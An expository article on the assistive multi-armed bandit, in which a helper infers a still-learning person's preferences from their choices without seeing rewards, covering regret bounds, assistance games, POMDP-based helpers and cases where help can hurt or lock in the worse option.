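# Helping a person who is still learning what they want, when the helper cannot see the reward

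## Background: learning by trial, and a helper that sees choices but not rewards

Preference learning is the part of machine learning in which a computer infers what people want from their choices. News feeds, film recommendations and some robots that work alongside people rely on it. Many people are still learning what is good for them, but most methods assume that they already know and only occasionally choose wrongly.

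A person is setting up a desk with a robot's help. They put the monitor on the left for a few days, then in the middle, then try working standing up. At the end of each day they know how their back feels, but the robot sees only the arrangement they chose. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) introduces its problem with a case like this. If the robot assumes that every arrangement reflects a settled preference, it will get the person's preferences wrong, because some of the arrangements were experiments. A robot that allows for the experimenting might do better, and might even suggest an arrangement the person would never have tried alone.

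But the robot learns about comfort only through the person's choices, and the person had that information first. So the robot knows less about the reward than the person whose choices it is meant to improve. Chan and colleagues grant that, from a certain perspective, this looks "hopelessly difficult". The robot still has some room to help because people can have good information and use it badly. Somebody can feel every ache and still end up with the second-best desk because they stopped experimenting on day three.

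### The multi-armed bandit

The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and must decide which to play with each coin. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the name to "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The original motivation was clinical trials, which Thompson was thinking about in 1933. In a trial, a doctor must pick a treatment for the next patient before anyone is sure which one works.

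*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, with K options (the arms) and T rounds. In each round the player picks one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution. The distributions stay fixed, but the player doesn't know them, and picking one arm gives no information about the rewards the other arms would have produced. In the desk example, each arrangement has good days and bad days, and the odds of each stay fixed. The person's tastes stay the same while their knowledge of those tastes changes.

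Say arrangement A is comfortable on 70% of days and arrangement B on 50%, and count a comfortable day as a reward of 1 and any other day as 0. Someone who knew this would use A every day, and each day with B costs them 0.2 comfortable days on average. Regret is the sum of these costs:

$$R(T) = \sum_k (\mu^* - \mu_k)\, N_k(T)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $\mu_k$ is the average reward of arm k, and $N_k(T)$ is the number of rounds out of T in which arm k was chosen. A person who tosses a coin each morning chooses B on about 500 days out of 1,000 and has a regret of 100. After 2,000 days the regret is 200, so the average stays at 0.1 per round. A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, so tossing a coin is not consistent.

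A person who tries both arrangements and then always uses the one with the better record can get stuck with the worse one. Suppose they try each once, and A has a bad day and B a good one, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. A's average is then zero, while B's will always stay above zero because it includes that one good day. So the person never goes back to A, and loses about 200 comfortable days out of the first 1,000. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the failure of this greedy strategy to motivate deliberate exploration. Exploring means taking an arm to learn about it, and exploiting means taking the arm that looks best on the record so far. Too much of either lowers the total reward.

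According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Robbins had a procedure in 1952 whose average regret goes to zero. In 1985, Lai and Robbins showed that even a good strategy's total regret over T rounds must grow at least logarithmically with T.

The reason is that a bad run can make a good arm look poor. If B's record stands at 50%, B might be a 50% arrangement, or it might be slightly better than A and have had bad luck. The chance of that much bad luck shrinks exponentially with the number of trials, at a rate that depends on how different the two distributions are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 0.087 for 50% against 70%). Wrongly giving up on B could mean choosing the worse arm for something like T rounds, so the player wants the probability of that mistake to be about one in T. This takes roughly log T / 0.087 trials of B. The formula gives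 about 79 trials and a regret of 16 for 1,000 rounds, and about 158 trials and a regret of 32 for a million rounds, compared with a regret of 100,000 for the coin-tosser over a million rounds. The theorem concerns the long run, so these figures are only rough.

The floor also applies only to strategies that do well whatever the arms are. Always using A, for example, has no regret if A is best but a great deal otherwise. In *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011) require regret to grow more slowly than any positive power of T on every bandit, and they call only strategies that meet this condition "consistent". Chan and colleagues use the word to mean only that average regret goes to zero, and the logarithmic floor does not hold under that weaker condition.

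Six ways of choosing come up throughout this literature, some as serious strategies and some as rough pictures of how people behave.

- A greedy chooser takes the arm with the best average so far.
- An epsilon-greedy chooser does the same most of the time, but with a small probability ε takes an arm at random. With ε fixed at 0.1, B gets at least one day in twenty for ever, so the strategy is not consistent. It becomes consistent if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough that every arm keeps getting trials.
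- Under win-stay-lose-shift, the person repeats the last arm if it paid and switches to another at random if it did not. In the desk example they would leave A after 30% of days and B after 50%, which in the long run puts them at B for three days in eight. That is barely better than the coin.
- In Thompson sampling, the chooser holds a probability distribution over how good each arm might be, draws one guess per arm from it, and takes the arm with the highest guess. Each arm then gets trials in proportion to the chance that it is the best one.
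- With an upper-confidence rule, the chooser adds to each arm's average a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the highest total. In the version that Salomon and colleagues describe, the bonus is $\sqrt{2 \log t / n}$ in round t for an arm with n trials behind it. In round 100, that comes to 0.96 for an arm with 10 trials and 0.32 for an arm with 90. This version matches the logarithmic floor up to a constant factor. Chan and colleagues use a noisy Bayesian relative, the upper credible limit, which serves as a model of human behaviour.
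- The Gittins index, from 1979, boils each arm's record down to one number: the guaranteed payment per round that would be exactly as attractive as carrying on with that arm while free to stop. Taking the arm with the highest index is the best possible policy for someone who starts with the right prior beliefs and discounts future rewards at a constant rate.

### Inferring the reward from the choices

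A helper watching the person sees which arms they choose but none of the rewards. The usual tool here is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function behind a record of behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identify the method's key assumption, that the behaviour is optimal or approximately optimal.

Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. A person who uses B every day may love it or may use it only out of habit, and we can't tell which from the record alone. Lawrence Chan makes the general point in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, his look back at the 2019 paper. Any behaviour can be explained as a preference, a bias or a mixture of the two, so anyone inferring what a person wants has to assume something about how people choose.

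The earliest work assumed that people are perfectly rational. They aren't, so later work assumed that people are noisily optimal, meaning they know the best option and choose it most often, with random slips. In the common Boltzmann form, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value, so worse mistakes are rarer. Chan and colleagues use a simpler form for bandits, in which the person knows how good the arms are and takes the best one except in a small share of rounds, when they pick at random. If that share is 10%, the person with the desk uses A on about 95 days in 100, and the watcher can identify the best option by counting how often each is chosen.

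Counting choices works when slips are random and independent of one another, because they average out. A learner's mistakes depend on the learner's past experience, and one mistake can lead to the next, so they do not average out.

The greedy person whose only day with A was a bad one now uses B every day. A watcher who assumes noisy optimality with 10% random choices calculates that the person is 19 times as likely to choose B on a given day if B is the better arrangement than if A is (95% against 5%). Ten more days of B therefore multiply the watcher's odds by 19 to the tenth power, about six trillion, in favour of the wrong arrangement. But the person would have made those ten choices however uncomfortable B was on those days. The watcher has counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence, although they all rest on one bad day with A and one good day with B.

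Chan and colleagues call this kind of error "stateful and self-reinforcing". Each choice of B keeps the person away from A, and only more days with A could correct the error. They prove that a helper that takes the choices at face value and acts on them can make the error permanent. They also remark that "inverse reinforcement learning" is something of a misnomer, because reinforcement learning is about learning from rewards, while the inverse problem usually concerns someone with nothing left to learn.

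### Where the idea came from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014; first version 2007) gives a general model of helping someone whose goal is hidden. In the model, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, given the actions so far. This makes the problem a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential problem in which part of the state is hidden and the decision-maker must infer it from signals.

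The model allows the person to behave in any way, but Fern and colleagues started by assuming that people are "close to rational" so that the assistant could quickly form a usable picture of a new user. Their assistant substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments with human subjects and in finding folders on a desktop computer. In all of these tasks, the user already knows what they want.

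Fern's group had treated the person as part of the environment, a source of actions for the assistant to interpret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) made the person a second player, in a model they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and later work mostly calls an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Both know the prior distribution that θ comes from, but only the human sees θ itself. Because they share the human's actual reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it. The human may even accept a worse result now in order to be better understood later. Since the human sees θ at the start, the model does not cover a person who is still learning what they want.

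Chan and colleagues dropped that last assumption. By Chan's account, the project began in the summer of 2017, when he was an intern at Berkeley and Hadfield-Menell suggested it to him. It seemed to them "very weird" to assume that people know their own reward function. Someone who has never eaten durian or cilantro has to taste it to find out whether they like it. Chan's first draft was a modified assistance game called "cooperative reinforcement learning". After a rejection, the team narrowed it to bandits. In the resulting assistive bandit, the person suggests an arm, the helper decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward. Narrowing it got the paper published, but Chan thinks it also removed most of what had made the original formalism interesting.

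He writes that hardly anyone in AI safety has since built on the paper, mainly because assistance games never caught on. They were too hard to apply to large models, and by 2022 the default was to train a reward model on people's stated preferences and optimise against it, without a person acting alongside the machine.

This may be a little harsh on assistance games in general, which have kept developing. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended them from toy problems with around ten possible reward parameters or fewer to a problem with about 10<sup>400</sup>. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which they take turns. But in all three the human knows the objective and the assistant has to discover it, so most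 of this development has not addressed people who are still finding out what they like.

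## The assistive bandit: who sees what, who acts, and how a helper is computed

Chan and colleagues compare the assistive bandit to teleoperation, in which an operator sends commands to a robot and the robot decides what to carry out. Each round has three steps.

1. The person suggests an arm, going by the arms pulled so far and the rewards they paid.
2. The helper sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one. It can use every suggestion up to now and every arm it has pulled, but no rewards.
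3. The person sees which arm the helper pulled and receives the reward.

In round $t$, the person suggests arm $h_t$, the helper pulls arm $a_t$, and the pull yields reward $r_t$. The suggestion $h_t$ can depend on $a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}$, while $a_t$ can depend only on $h_1, a_1, \dots, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, h_t$. Regret counts the arms the helper pulls, so a bad suggestion adds no regret if the helper overrides it.

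### Five days at the desk

In this example, the greedy person from the background section, who got stuck with arrangement B, tries each arrangement once and then suggests whichever has the better average. If there is a tie, they repeat yesterday's suggestion. The helper knows this rule. It goes along with the first two suggestions, and on days 3 and 4 it sets up A instead.

| Day | Person suggests | Helper sets up | Comfortable? (only the person knows) | Person's record that evening | What the suggestion tells the helper |
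|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | No | A: 0 of 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | B | B | Yes | A: 0 of 1, B: 1 of 1 | Nothing, since the person tries each once |
| 3 | B | A | Yes | A: 1 of 2, B: 1 of 1 | B's average is at least as high as A's |
| 4 | B | A | Yes | A: 2 of 3, B: 1 of 1 | The same, after another day of A |
| 5 | B | B | No | A: 2 of 3, B: 1 of 2 | The same again |

On day 6 the person suggests A. The helper has seen no rewards, but it can now infer a good deal about them. Only B's record changed on day 5, so the switch means that day 5 was bad. B's first day must have been good. If it had been bad, any good day for A would have made the person switch sooner, so A would have had none either, and the tie would have kept the person on B. So B has had one good day in two. A must have a better record than that, which means two or three good days in three, but the helper can't tell which.

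All this depends on knowing how the person chooses. If the person had chosen by tossing a coin every morning, the same six suggestions would carry no information about comfort.

### The floor and the ceiling

A helper that copies every suggestion has exactly the regret the person would have had alone, so the best helper for any person is never worse than no helper. This guarantee doesn't cover every trained helper. When Chan and colleagues trained one for a person who already followed the very strong Gittins index rule, it did slightly worse than copying would have, which they attributed to their approximate training method.

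The pair also cannot do better than a single bandit player who sees every reward could. That player could work out what the person would suggest and how the helper would respond, then pull the same arm. Chan and colleagues argue this in terms of information. For the same pulls and rewards, the helper has at most as much information about the arms as a player in an ordinary bandit. The logarithmic lower bound on regret therefore applies to the pair as well, under the same condition that they do well whatever the arms are.

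For the two desk arrangements over 1,000 days, the greedy person loses at least 30 comfortable days on average, just from the 15% chance of getting stuck after the first two days. By the long-run formula, a good bandit player loses very roughly 16, so a helper has room to reduce the greedy person's loss.

The ceiling applies only to people who start out not knowing which arm is best. Someone who knows the best arm from the beginning has information that no bandit player has, so a helper can keep the expected number of mistakes finite, however long the game goes on.

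### Taking turns, and stepping aside

In the standard mode, the person gives the helper a suggestion in every round before the helper acts, and the suggestion carries no penalty. Chan and colleagues also try two arrangements in which the person's choices take effect.

With turn-taking, the person and the helper alternate, so over 50 rounds the helper sees 25 of the person's choices instead of 50. It also has to pull arms early on, when it has seen very little, and it can't stop the person from making mistakes in later rounds, when the best arm may already be clear.

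In the preemptive mode, the helper goes first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. If it pulls an arm, it doesn't learn what the person would have chosen. To see a choice, it has to give up the round and accept whatever the person picks. The helper therefore faces its own trade-off between exploring and exploiting, where exploring means letting the person choose in order to learn about them.

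In both modes, the person's choice takes effect, so naming B as a signal means spending a day with B, which gives 0.2 fewer comfortable days on average. In the standard mode, the person could name B purely as a signal while the helper sets up A.

### Why the best helper solves a POMDP

If the person's rule for choosing is fixed, the person is part of the environment from the helper's side, and finding the best helper means solving a partially observable decision problem. The hidden state consists of the reward parameters, here the odds of a comfortable day under each arrangement, and the person's internal state, which is whatever they carry from one round to the next and use to choose. For the greedy person, this is the record of each arm. Someone who plays win-stay-lose-shift needs to remember only the last arm and whether it gave a reward, while a Thompson sampler carries a probability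 distribution for each arm.

In every round, the helper receives one signal, the person's suggestion, and pulls one arm. The helper doesn't see the resulting reward, but that reward changes the person's internal state, which produces the next suggestion. Knowing the reward parameters wouldn't be enough to predict that suggestion. The odds of comfort at the desk were the same on day 3 and day 6, but the person suggested B on one day and A on the other.

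The helper can't observe the hidden state, so it keeps a probability distribution over it and updates this by Bayes' rule after each suggestion. We can do the sum for day 6. Say that at the start every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Then two good days in three and three in three are equally likely for A. The first would give A an expected success rate of 60% and the second 80%, so the helper's estimate is 70%. For B, with one good day in two, it is 50%. (These happen to be the true odds, which is luck after so few days.)

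A good helper also has to consider how a pull will affect the person. Setting up A on day 3 gave the person another look at A, and the helper learned the result from what the person suggested afterwards. The POMDP solution accounts for this because it maximises the expected total reward over all the remaining rounds. The helper never needs to see the reward, which only has to be included in the total that the solver maximises.

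Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny problems. With four arms, each round has 16 possible combinations of suggestion and pull, so a table with a move for every possible 50-round history would need about 10<sup>60</sup> entries. The helper could instead simulate many possible futures before each move, but Chan and colleagues found this too slow for the large samples they wanted, so they trained a neural network to choose arms directly.

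### Training on simulated rewards

The training loop goes as follows.

1. Draw a success rate for each arm from the prior distribution.
2. Simulate a person with a fixed learning rule for 50 rounds. The person makes suggestions, the network pulls arms, and the computer generates rewards and shows them to the simulated person.
3. Do this 5,000 times, then adjust the network so that choices followed by higher total reward become more likely. This is a policy gradient method, and the version used here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).
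4. Repeat from the start with new arms, 100 times in all.

That comes to 500,000 simulated games and 25 million rounds. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from round to round. In each round it takes as input the arm it pulled last and the person's new suggestion, and it outputs a probability for each arm. The memory replaces the explicit probability distribution over hidden states.

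Training uses the simulated rewards only for the adjustments in step 3, and the network never receives them as input. After training, the helper can therefore work with a person whose rewards nobody measures, as long as that person resembles the simulated ones. The helper relies on the prior and the model of the person instead of the missing reward, so it is only as good as they are. If a real person chooses by some other rule, the helper receives no reward that it could use to detect the mistake. Chan and colleagues found that a helper trained for the wrong rule can leave people worse off.

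Their test bed has four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm pays either 1 or 0, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of four such arms pays 80% of the time on average, so someone who always knew it would collect about 40, someone who picked at random would collect 25, and the random picker's regret would be 15. The simulated people follow one of five learning rules:

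- epsilon-greedy, with a random choice in 10% of rounds
- win-stay-lose-shift
- Thompson sampling
- the upper credible limit
- the Gittins index, with future rewards discounted by 10% per round

For comparison, Chan and colleagues also simulate a noisily optimal person, who makes random choices at the same 10% rate. The averages come from 100,000 simulated games. They list the use of simple bandit rules instead of actual human behaviour among the study's main limitations.

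### Scaling up, for people who know their goal

*AssistanceZero* applies the same approach to a much larger problem, again with a fixed model of the person and a POMDP for the helper. A player builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The player can see the plan of the house, but the assistant can't. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them a point, and each wrong one loses them a point. There are over 20,000 possible actions, but only a small share are valid at any moment.

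The first attempt, which used a recurrent network and PPO much like the desk helper's training, failed. The simulated player needed about 200 block actions when building alone and 203 with this assistant, which built none of the house. The assistant probably failed because its reward was noisy. The shared reward depends partly on the player's actions, which the assistant hardly controls, and even a sensible guess about an unknown house is often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing blocks loses points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. Several fixes raised its share of the house to only 7%.

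The method that worked separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. One network produces four outputs: a probability for each action the assistant could take, an estimate of the total reward still to come, a prediction of which block belongs at each point of the finished house, and a prediction of the player's next action. A tree search then tries out sequences of actions, using the predicted player actions to simulate responses and the predicted house to score the results. The real plan is available during training, so the network's predictions of the house can be corrected directly, without waiting for later rewards.

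This assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search switched off after training, so the gain didn't come from extra computation during play.

The simulated player still has to resemble a real one. *AssistanceZero* compares eight models of the player, using 18 recorded building sessions with five people. The two models that only maximised reward predicted people's next actions poorly and built far too fast. Models trained to imitate the recordings predicted much better but built too slowly. After ten minutes, the best predictor had finished 41% of the house, while real players had finished 80%. Combining imitation with planning raised the 41% to 75% with only slightly worse predictions, and assistants trained with such combined models did best overall. The assistant trained with the chosen model reduced the simulated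 player's actions from 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3%.

Sixteen people then built the same house several times, alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the new assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and an expert human helper at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant removed similar ones.

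The study is small, but it shows that a helper trained entirely on a simulated person can be useful to real people. The players saw the plan as a transparent overlay, so they did not have to learn what they wanted. To train the same system for someone who is still deciding what sort of house they like, we would need a model of how people form that preference while they build.

### From blocks to conversation

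In August 2025, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* reported that assistance games had still not been applied to modern language-model agents. It proposes a version of the assistance game in which the possible goals are sentences, with no fixed list, and the user's goals can change during the interaction.

*AssistanceZero* had sketched how one might train such an agent. A language model plays a user with a particular task, the assistant sees only the messages, and another model that knows the task judges the outcome. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, train assistants in essentially this way, varying only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare them. When the simulated user was a language model told to play the part, people preferred the trained assistant to the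 untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. That assistant's score had improved in training, but the improvement didn't carry over to people. When the simulator had first learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. So the quality of the simulated user matters here too, even when the user is assumed to know what they want.

An assistant can also plan during the conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing solvers, including the one in *AssistanceZero*, can't handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. Their assistant keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user means. Before each move, it simulates the user's likely answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing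 them, and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble to the user. On a household planning task, its plans satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model played the users in these tests, but the assistant simulated users with a different model, which makes the result a little more convincing.

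All of these systems need a model of the person because the helper can't check its guesses against a reward. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human still has a private preference in each round, but the assistant sees the shared reward afterwards and can learn from it by trial and error. With an efficient algorithm, the pair can then earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This guarantee depends on feedback, so it doesn't carry over to the assistive bandit, where the helper receives none.

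In most of this work, the hidden state is only the person's goal. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add how hard the person finds it to evaluate a big change. A programmer may turn down a good rewrite of their code because checking it would take all afternoon. The assistant jointly estimates what the person wants and how much they can comfortably assess, and it plans two proposals ahead, taking into account what each answer would reveal. This is closer to the assistive bandit, since the person's response depends on more than their preferences. But the limit on what they can assess stays fixed, whereas a learner's record changes with every reward. The method has so far run only in simulations.

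## When help beats leaving the person alone

A helper that copies the person's every suggestion does exactly as well as no helper. The easiest case in which it can do better is when the person already knows which option is best but sometimes chooses another by mistake.

### A person who knows what they want

Suppose the person at the desk knows that arrangement A is comfortable on 70% of days and B on 50%. They are careless, though, and name A on 60% of mornings and B on the other 40%, independently each morning. Without help, their chance of a comfortable day is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 lower than if they always chose A.

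The helper can keep a tally of the suggestions and always set up the arrangement with the higher count. Chan and colleagues prove that this helper's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le \sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$$

Here $f_*$ is the share of rounds in which the person names the best arm, $f_i$ is the share for arm $i$, and the sum runs over all the other arms.

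The helper makes a mistake only on days when B's count equals or exceeds A's. A's lead grows by 0.2 a day on average, so such days become rarer. By a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of a long run of bad luck, the chance of a mistake on day t is at most $e^{-ct}$, where c = (√0.6 − √0.4)², or about 0.0202. Adding this up over all days gives an expected total of at most 1/c, or about 49.5, mistaken days. Each mistake loses 0.2 comfortable days, so the helper's expected total loss is at most about 9.9 comfortable days. A person left alone is expected to lose more than that after about 124 days.

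The true figure is lower. With two arms, A's lead is a random walk, so we can calculate the average exactly. Over an endless game, B leads on an average of 10 days and the counts are level on an average of 4. If the helper tosses a coin on the level days, it loses an average of 2.4 comfortable days in total, as many as the person alone would lose in 30 days.

The limit depends heavily on how clearly the person favours the best arm. It is about 0.35 if they name A on 95% of days and about 1,000 if they name A on 51%. In the 51% case, the person alone would take roughly 10,000 days to lose that much. The theorem covers both cases, because it only requires the person to name the best arm more often than any other.

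The 2019 simulations are consistent with this. In the four-armed, 50-round test, a noisily optimal person who picks at random in 10% of rounds loses about 1.5 rewards. A helper trained for that person recovered 1.46 of those rewards.

### A fixed goal that the helper can't see

Fern and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for tasks with several steps, such as finding a folder on a computer. The person has one fixed goal. Before each step, the helper makes an offer, such as a shortcut to a folder. If the offer suits the goal, the person takes it and saves effort. Otherwise they ignore it and lose nothing. A helper that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so regret is the number of offers the person turns down.

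The helper keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far, each weighted by its prior probability. It then makes the offer that suits the goals with the largest total weight.

Every refusal removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the refused offer suited goals with at least half the weight, the helper can rule out all of those goals. If it suited goals with less than half, then so did every alternative, including the step the person took instead. Only goals that fit that step remain, so less than half the weight is left.

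A person whose goal has a prior probability of 1/8 therefore refuses at most three offers. The expected number of refusals across all goals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. For four goals with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, that limit is 1.75 refusals. With 226 equally likely goals, the number of folders in one of the tests, the person refuses at most seven offers.

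If the helper starts with the wrong probabilities, the limit on the average number of refusals rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one. A helper that doesn't know the probabilities can treat all goals as equally likely, and the number of refusals never exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. Fern and colleagues also construct tasks in which no helper can average fewer than half that many refusals. They leave open whether the gap between these two limits can be closed.

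This is a good result for such a simple rule, because finding the best possible helper is PSPACE-complete even in this restricted model. This means the problem is among the hardest solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and probably has no fast general solution.

The guarantee assumes that the person can already do the task well alone, recognises and accepts useful help, and is not harmed by unhelpful offers. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010), which contains an earlier version of the proof, describes its results as "confined to unobtrusively assisting a competent agent".

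Help of this kind worked in practice too, at least in small games. In user studies published in 2014, 12 computer science students played a game in which they fetched objects through a grid of rooms, opening a door at each step. Two versions of the helper, which opened doors for them, saved an average of 51% and 55% of the actions that the best unaided play would need. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and a helper that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game, the two versions saved 54% and 64%, but the guarantee doesn't cover that game because the students couldn't ignore the helper's actions.

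It also doesn't cover someone who is still learning. The helper rules out goals permanently, so every action the person takes must be consistent with their true goal. In the five-day desk example, the person suggested B on days 2 to 5 and switched to A on day 6. A helper that ruled out A because of the day 2 suggestion would have eliminated the arrangement that turned out to be better. In the assistive bandit, the person also can't ignore bad help, since they have to spend the day with whatever the helper sets up.

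### A learner who goes by the averages

Chan and colleagues prove that if a person suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm, there is a helper that makes the pair consistent. This condition covers a large class of learners, including the greedy chooser, who always suggests that arm, and the epsilon-greedy chooser, who usually does.

The helper tries every arm on a fixed schedule, less and less often over time but without ever stopping. In all other rounds, it plays the arm the person has suggested most often.

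For example, the helper could experiment on days numbered with perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), setting up A on the odd squares and B on the even ones. It would then experiment on 100 of the first 10,000 days and 1,000 of the first million. The greedy person whose only day with A was bad would normally never try A again. With this helper, they get A on days 9, 25, 49 and 81, whatever they suggest.

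The proof goes as follows.

1. Each arm gets an unlimited number of trials, so its average in the person's record approaches its true average.
2. From some day on, A therefore has the best record and keeps it.
3. From then on, the person suggests A more often than B. B may have a large lead in the tally, but the lead is finite, so A eventually overtakes it.
4. After that, the helper sets up B only on its scheduled days. These make up an ever smaller share of the total, so the average regret goes to zero.

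Step 3 can take a while. Suppose an epsilon-greedy person suggests the arm with the better record on 95% of days, and B has the better record for the first 200 days. B then leads the tally of suggestions by about 180. Once A's record is better, A gains on B by an average of 0.9 suggestions a day, so it needs another 200 days to catch up. During that time, the person already has a better idea than the helper of which arm to choose, but the helper still sets up B on most days.

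In the long run, the person still loses far fewer comfortable days with the helper than alone. By day 10,000, the scheduled experiments have put the person at B on 50 days, losing 10 comfortable days. By day one million, that loss has reached 100. An epsilon-greedy person alone would choose B on one day in twenty for ever, losing about 100 comfortable days in the first 10,000 and about 10,000 in the first million. The helper also loses some comfortable days before the tally settles, but this additional loss stops growing.

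A greedy person explores too little, and the helper's schedule makes up for that. An epsilon-greedy person explores enough but never stops making random choices, which the helper's tally filters out. The helper only has to know that the person favours the arm with the best record. It needs no prior over the rewards and doesn't have to know how often the person chooses at random.

Consistency is a weak guarantee, though. If the experiments happen on square-numbered days, the number of comfortable days lost to them grows with the square root of the total number of days. By day one million, the loss is about three times the 32 comfortable days that a good bandit player would lose, according to the rough long-run formula.

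The schedule also requires the helper to override the person repeatedly and keep returning to every arm, including the bad ones. That is fine for desk arrangements, but with 20,000 options it would take far too long. With medicines, trying the wrong one even once might do lasting harm.

How the person chooses also matters. Someone who uses an upper-confidence rule may ask for B because B has had few trials, even though A has done better so far. A helper that tallies requests would count this exploratory request in B's favor.

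### Locking on to the worse arm

A helper could skip the experiments and just play the arm the person has suggested most often. This works for the careless person at the start of the section. Chan and colleagues show that this rule is consistent even if the suggestions aren't independent, as long as the best arm ends up as the person's most frequent choice. But a learner might never come to choose the best arm most often, because the helper's tally now determines which arms they experience.

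Chan and colleagues study a "1½-arm bandit", which has one arm of known value and one of unknown value. They prove that a greedy learner and a helper of this kind can get stuck choosing the worse arm forever.

Suppose the known arm is worth 0.5 per round, and the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.7. To break ties, the person suggests the unknown arm when they haven't tried it yet or when its average so far is exactly 0.5, and the helper follows the latest suggestion when the tally is tied.

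In round 1, the person suggests the unknown arm and the helper plays it. With probability 0.3, the arm gives no reward. Its average is then 0, so in round 2 the person suggests the known arm. Each arm now has one suggestion, and the helper breaks the tie by following the latest one and playing the known arm. The person learns nothing new about the unknown arm, so in round 3 they suggest the known arm again, which puts it ahead in the tally. The pair then stays on the known arm forever and loses 0.2 per round, so the average regret is at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per round.

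The general proof has the same two parts. First, once the person and the helper choose the known arm in the same round, they will both choose it in every later round. Second, there is a positive probability that they will choose it in the same round.

However, the greedy learner can also get stuck without help. They abandon the unknown arm for good the first time its failures outnumber its successes, which happens with probability 3/7, or about 43%. With the helper, the probability of getting stuck is about a third. If the unknown arm has built up a lead in the tally, the helper keeps playing it for a while after the person gives up on it, and a few good results can restore the person's confidence. So the theorem shows that this helper fails to rescue a greedy learner, but not that the learner would have done better alone.

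Chan and colleagues found harm of that kind in their experiments. When they trained helpers to expect a noisily optimal person, reward was lower with help than without it for four of the five learning rules.

A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the person is epsilon-greedy and chooses at random in 10% of rounds. Alone, they return to the unknown arm in at least one round in twenty, discover that it is better, and in the long run lose 0.01 per round. If the helper plays the most frequent suggestion, an early failure can put the known arm ahead in the tally. The helper then ignores the person's occasional suggestions of the unknown arm, so the person never discovers that it is better. With the same rules for ties, the probability that the pair stays on the known arm forever is at least 24%. The pair's long-run loss therefore averages at least 0.049 per round, nearly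 five times what the person would lose alone.

The person's random choices had been protecting them from their own early mistakes, but the helper treated those choices as noise and removed them. The helper with a schedule also removes the random choices, but it replaces them with its own experiments.

### The gains when the helper knows the learning rule

The helpers in these proofs follow simple fixed rules. Chan and colleagues also trained a neural network as the helper for each of their five simulated learners, so each helper had the right model of its person. Over 50 rounds with four arms, the average reward changed as follows:

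| How the person chooses | Change in total reward with help |
|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 |

The four gains are statistically clear. For scale, always knowing the best arm is worth about 15 rewards more than picking at random.

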